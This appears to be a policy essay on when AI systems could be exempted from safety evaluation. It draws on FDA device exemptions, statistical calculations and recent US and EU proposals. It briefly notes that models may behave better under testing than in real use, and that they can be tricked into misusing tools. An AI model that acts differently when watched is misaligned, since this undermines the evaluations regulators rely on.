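Some AI tests are also easy to repeat. A company that tests a new implant on patients has to recruit them and wait for results, while a developer can run an existing hacking test on another model overnight. This is a better reason to run short, frequent tests than to run none. The results can still be misleading. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a model may have seen the test questions during training, or may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

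The most persuasive argument for exemption is that most small models are much like others already in use. Suppose a shop takes a popular small model and trains it further to sort customer emails. Thousands of businesses have probably done something similar, so an evaluation would be unlikely to find a danger they had all missed. Such a model is about as close as AI comes to an exempt device like a bedpan. The argument is weaker when the further training adds a new ability, such as writing malware, because the model may then resemble the others only in its design.

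The Ada Lovelace Institute also accepts that expensive rules could favour large companies, and suggests that policymakers consider lighter rules for small companies with few users. The number of users is a sensible criterion because it affects how far harm can spread. But a small company that publishes a model's weights may not know how many people use it.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

In 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus urged the US Congress to create a system like the FDA's to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale uses of AI. Much of the debate since has been about the strictest part of the FDA's work, the approval of new drugs and class III devices.

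Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. They would require developers to show that a model is safe and get approval before selling it, with outside audits and a second approval for some high-risk applications. They concede that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, so its methods could miss unexpected abilities and risks to society.

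The AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" in a memo based on a meeting of experts who did not agree on everything. The institute argues that the FDA's methods fit applications best, because an application can be tested for a known purpose. For the underlying models, it thinks financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. But it still considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which to intervene. Companies have a strong reason to comply when they can't sell until they do, and the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market.

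Carpenter and Ezell attribute this power to required tests combined with a veto. The threat of refusal makes firms test more thoroughly, and a firm that will soon need approval for its next product wants to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers release new models often, so they should feel that pressure strongly. But a regulator might not learn that a model exists, or might see the original but not its modified versions. Carpenter and Ezell's most serious concern is that regulators have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk to measure.

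They suggest that regulators could learn enough from lighter rules, such as incident reporting, to make approval work later, much as they did from decades of experience with drugs. They acknowledge that the weakness of this plan is that the first catastrophe might be hard to recover from.

The main disagreement is whether anyone can usefully test a model before knowing what people will do with it. Progress since 2024 supports Stein and Dunlop for some dangers. Tests of hacking ability can now distinguish clearly between models, and the MONITOR Act would create something close to the approval requirement they proposed. The doubts remain for dangers nobody has thought of. A test of whether one agent can break into a network would probably not have revealed that hundreds of agents would organise an attack together.

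These proposals mainly concern the most capable models, so they offer little guidance on which AI systems could skip review. The AI Now Institute's most useful point here is that the FDA makes companies produce information as well as safe products. Before the agency existed, outsiders knew little about how drug companies' products worked. If a regulator exempts a model from evaluation, everyone loses some of the information the tests would have produced. The regulator can still require the developer to document how it trained the model, as the EU does for general-purpose models below its evaluation threshold.

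## What would a defensible exemption for AI systems look like?

A defensible exemption would cover AI systems that are not worth testing, and it would end once testing them became worthwhile. The record of medical device exemptions suggests how to write one, but a regulator first has to decide how much evidence would show that testing isn't worthwhile. For a powerful general-purpose model, probably no one has that much evidence.

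### How long must a clean record be?

We can rearrange the earlier inequality for when review is worthwhile to find the chance of serious harm at which testing starts to pay:

Break-even chance = cost of the test ÷ (share of the harm that the test prevents × size of the harm)

Suppose a regulator has followed *n* products of one type and none has caused serious harm. If each product has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the regulator can be 95% confident that the true chance is below 3/*n*. The record supports an exemption once 3/*n* is no higher than the break-even chance.

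All the figures in this table are illustrative, and each test is assumed to prevent half of the harm:

| | Cost of test | Harm if dangerous | Break-even chance | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple device | $100,000 | $10 million | 2% | 150 |
| Powerful general-purpose model | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Small model that sorts emails | $10,000 | $1 million | 2% | 150 |

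The test for the powerful model costs ten times as much as the device test, but the possible harm is a thousand times greater, so the record has to be a hundred times as long. That would take 15,000 such models, far more than anyone has, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected only 165 above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The email sorter needs no more evidence than the device, because it can't do much damage.

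One could object that 95% confidence is too strict for a calculation about average costs. If the regulator initially treats every value of *p* as equally likely, its best estimate of *p* after *n* clean cases is 1/(*n* + 2), so about 5,000 cases would be enough for the powerful model. The regulator may also know relevant facts beyond the case count, such as that an email sorter cannot spend money.

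The opposite problem, unreported harm, is at least as serious. A case counts as clean only if someone would have noticed and reported any harm. If people notice and report one harm in twenty, the device needs 3,000 cases and the powerful model needs 300,000.

### Models built on one another

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the cases are independent, so that each one is new evidence. AI models often are not independent, because developers build many of them on the same few base models, and faults in a base model can carry over to every model built on it.

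If 15,000 models descend from ten base models, 1,500 from each, and any danger would come entirely from the base model, the regulator has in effect seen only ten cases. Ten cases without harm are compatible with a chance of harm as high as 26%.

In reality a model probably inherits some faults and not others. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for groups whose members resemble one another:

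Effective cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of models in each family, and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated models) to 1 (identical).

| Likeness within a family (*ρ*) | Effective cases out of 15,000 | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 938 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a likeness of 0.01 removes 94% of the evidence. Nobody has measured the actual likeness, and it surely differs between dangers. For example, a model's knowledge of chemistry comes mostly from its base model, while a habit of insulting customers may come from later training.

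Models from different families can also fail at the same time. If someone publishes a new way to remove safeguards, thousands of models with clean records could become dangerous in the same week.

### What evaluations cost

The $1 million test is a guess that can be compared with real spending. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is roughly $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times to make the results statistically credible would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. One full run of PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

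These benchmarks mostly measure useful work rather than dangerous abilities, but a hacking test is similar in that an agent works through long tasks. The figures leave out most of the labour of designing tests and interpreting results. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. So $1 million seems plausible for a full evaluation of one leading model, but much too high for a screening test.

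A cheaper test makes an exemption harder to justify. If the powerful model's test cost $36,000 and worked equally well, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.0007%, and the regulator would need more than 400,000 clean cases.

Small developers have a legitimate complaint, though. These sums are almost negligible for a model that cost $50 million or more to train, but a start-up that adapts a small model for a few thousand dollars could spend more on testing it than on building it. California's legislators had this in mind when they added a revenue threshold to SB 53. The threshold, then $100 million, was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups," according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law raised it to $500 million.

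In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require audits and evaluations before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls these requirements a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to become a frontier developer. Whether they keep newcomers out depends on the threshold at which they apply and who pays for them, and the blueprint doesn't specify either.

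Developers can save money by shortening tests, but mainly simple ones. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Screening a model for what it can do unaided, which is often the greater worry, therefore costs more than screening it for what it knows. Sharing results would also save money, since a company, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same test on the same model.

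### Too few evaluators, and tests that miss the danger

More funding would not immediately produce enough qualified evaluators. Khan points out that the certified assessors OpenAI's plan relies on do not exist yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to meet the White House's deadline for hiring auditors. If lawmakers also required full evaluations of thousands of small models, the same few experts would have less time for the strongest models.

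Some tests may not be worth that time. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Even established tests can understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limit on an agent's computation changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator who keeps the limit low to save money may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless.

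In the break-even formula, the less harm a test prevents, the stronger the case for exemption. If the $1 million test prevented only 1% of the harm instead of half, the break-even chance would rise to 1%, and 300 clean cases would be enough. That is a good reason to excuse developers from that test, but it is not evidence that their models are safe. A regulator would therefore have to rely on other protections, such as limiting what the model can access.

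Together, these objections strongly support exempting some AI systems from safety evaluation, but only weakly support exempting the few most capable. Most of the work in designing an exemption is deciding which of the systems in between should qualify.

### An exemption in two sentences

A regulator might write something like this, with the numbers again only illustrative:

> A language model is exempt from safety evaluation if it only sorts or labels text, cannot run code or use the internet, and was trained with no more than 10^22 FLOP, including the training of any model it was built on or learned from. This exemption ends on December 31, 2028.

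The regulator should publish its reasons with the rule, as the FDA did with its four factors, so that others can tell when those reasons no longer hold. The closest AI equivalent is the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. Under that text, a Commerce Department official would set the thresholds to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The official would have to consider, among other things, how much more efficient algorithms and hardware had become.

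These are sensible criteria, but the official could only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower them.

Publishing criteria has drawbacks too. A developer can train a model to fall just under a known limit, and a regulator that wants to change a binding rule usually has to invite comments and justify the change. Secret criteria would be worse, since small developers couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them. The sample's clause about earlier models closes the distillation loophole, but it would also deny the exemption to many harmless models that learned from a large one. Their developers could ask for a separate exemption.

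The ban on running code and using the internet works like the FDA's limits on exemption. Suppose a shop lets its email sorter issue refunds. The model hasn't changed, but it can now be tricked into giving away money, so someone should look at it again. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's July text would require developers to publish a new report after a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change called for a risk assessment. This requirement applies only to models above 10^26 operations, so it would not bring an exempt model under review.

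*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, would also count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extended someone else's frontier model, for example by letting it use tools. Exemptions should work the same way, because the original developer may never hear of the change. The objection is that companies change their software every week and can't ask a lawyer each time. A short list of triggers, such as letting the model run code, spend money or contact strangers, is easier to follow than a phrase like "significant change," though the list will miss changes nobody has thought of. The FDA uses both broad wording and a list.

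### Excusing some duties but not others

The sample exempts a narrow kind of model from every test. A regulator could also exempt a broader group from only some tests. For example, it might waive the biological weapons tests for a model trained to write legal contracts but still require a short hacking test if the model can run code.

Lawmakers have mostly assigned duties by company size. Under the July text, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed organisation to judge whether its framework was adequate.

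Tiers like these spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that an earlier federal draft would have applied the lighter duties to a heavily funded laboratory with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July text has the same gap because its framework and audit requirements apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory could spend $10 billion on a model, sell nothing, and need neither a framework nor an audit. Lawmakers could fix this by making either threshold sufficient.

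Partial exemptions add categories, and each one creates another boundary to argue about, so a few broad groups are probably better than the thousand or so entries on the FDA's 2017 list.

### Expiry dates

If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the sample's limit will still leave a tenfold margin below the EU's threshold when it expires. Renewal would then require someone to recheck that rate and review what exempt models had done.

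US proposals have mostly put expiry dates on things other than exemptions. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would give new duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, including suggesting better definitions of who is covered. According to the Cato Institute, all the provisions on CAISI would lapse after three years. If Congress did not renew them, the country would lose part of its oversight while models below the thresholds stayed exempt.

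The same draft would restrict state laws on AI development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. This is closer to an exemption with an end date, because it would free developers from some state rules for a fixed time. Under the July FRONTIER text, the official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision, but an exemption would continue if the official missed a review.

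A definition can also change as AI improves, without anyone having to revise a number. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, which keeps auditors' attention on the leaders. But a model that can break into a well-defended network today might not count as frontier in 2028, even though it could still break in.

The main objection to expiry dates is that a busy regulator may miss one, and thousands of developers of harmless systems would suddenly need evaluations that nobody has time to do. A six-month grace period, like the one the FDA gave stapler manufacturers, would reduce that risk.

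### What exempt developers would still owe

An exemption could still require the developer to register the model's name, a contact, the computation used and the base model, and to report any serious harm. Registering might take an hour. Listing the base model would be especially useful because, if it turned out to be dangerous, the regulator could find the developers who had used it. The regulator could also count models that share a base model as one when deciding how much weight to give a record of no reported harm.

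The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models come closest to this, and US laws have no equivalent below their compute threshold. Even for larger models, regulators depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Registration is harder to defend for students and hobbyists, who publish many models and would probably ignore the rule. The regulator could require registration only when a model passes some number of downloads or a business starts selling it. A hosting site would often know the download count better than the developer.

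### Testing a few exempt systems at random

Regulators could also test a random sample of exempt systems each year to learn about products they no longer examine. Current AI laws and the main federal proposals do not seem to include such testing.

Testing 300 exempt models would cost about $1.3 million at the leaderboard's average of $4,400 per model. If 2% of exempt models had become dangerous in a way the test could detect, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Finding none would show only that the share was probably below 1%. That limit is low enough for the email sorters in the earlier table but fifty times too high for the powerful general-purpose models.

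A purely random sample would also waste money, because most tests would be of obscure variations of the same few models. It would be better to test all widely used base models and then choose at random among the models derived from them, with extra weight on the most popular and those closest to the limit.

Companies could object to paying for a random test they did nothing to prompt, so the regulator should pay for it. A more serious problem is that the regulator can only sample models it knows about, and someone who has trained a small model to write malware will not register it.

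### Withdrawing an exemption quickly

AI regulators should be able to withdraw an exemption within weeks. The FDA tightened its policy on Covid-19 antibody tests that quickly, but took years with surgical staplers. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would apply to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, according to Khan.

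Anthropic's position is less clear now. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill the company had been showing lawmakers might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

An order against one model does not withdraw the exemption for others like it. If researchers discovered that many small models could help with a biological weapon, officials would want to require testing for the whole group rather than act against each developer separately. The July FRONTIER text's power to raise thresholds would not help, and Congress might have to pass a new law.

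A regulator with the power to suspend exemptions immediately could misuse it, or use it in a panic over one badly reported incident. To limit this risk, each suspension could expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator had published its evidence and begun a normal rule change. There is also a case for being slower to grant exemptions to models with public weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

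### When the regulator says nothing

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, though CAISI could not block a release. Khan reports that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the protection would depend on whether Congress gave CAISI enough staff to keep up. Similarly, an FDA petition for exemption is granted by default if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days.

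The FRONTIER Act's July text would also let developers benefit from delay, though less obviously. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation within a year after the government first licensed one with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if the government never licensed one.

Treating a missed deadline as a refusal also has a drawback. A developer with a harmless product could wait months because an agency was short of staff, and a large company could survive that wait more easily than a small one. It makes sense to base the default on how much harm a mistake could do. If the regulator misses a deadline for a product like the email sorter, the developer could release the product and still meet the basic duties. A model that might break into networks should wait, but its developer should be able to go to another approved evaluator if the first is too slow.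 Khan notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.
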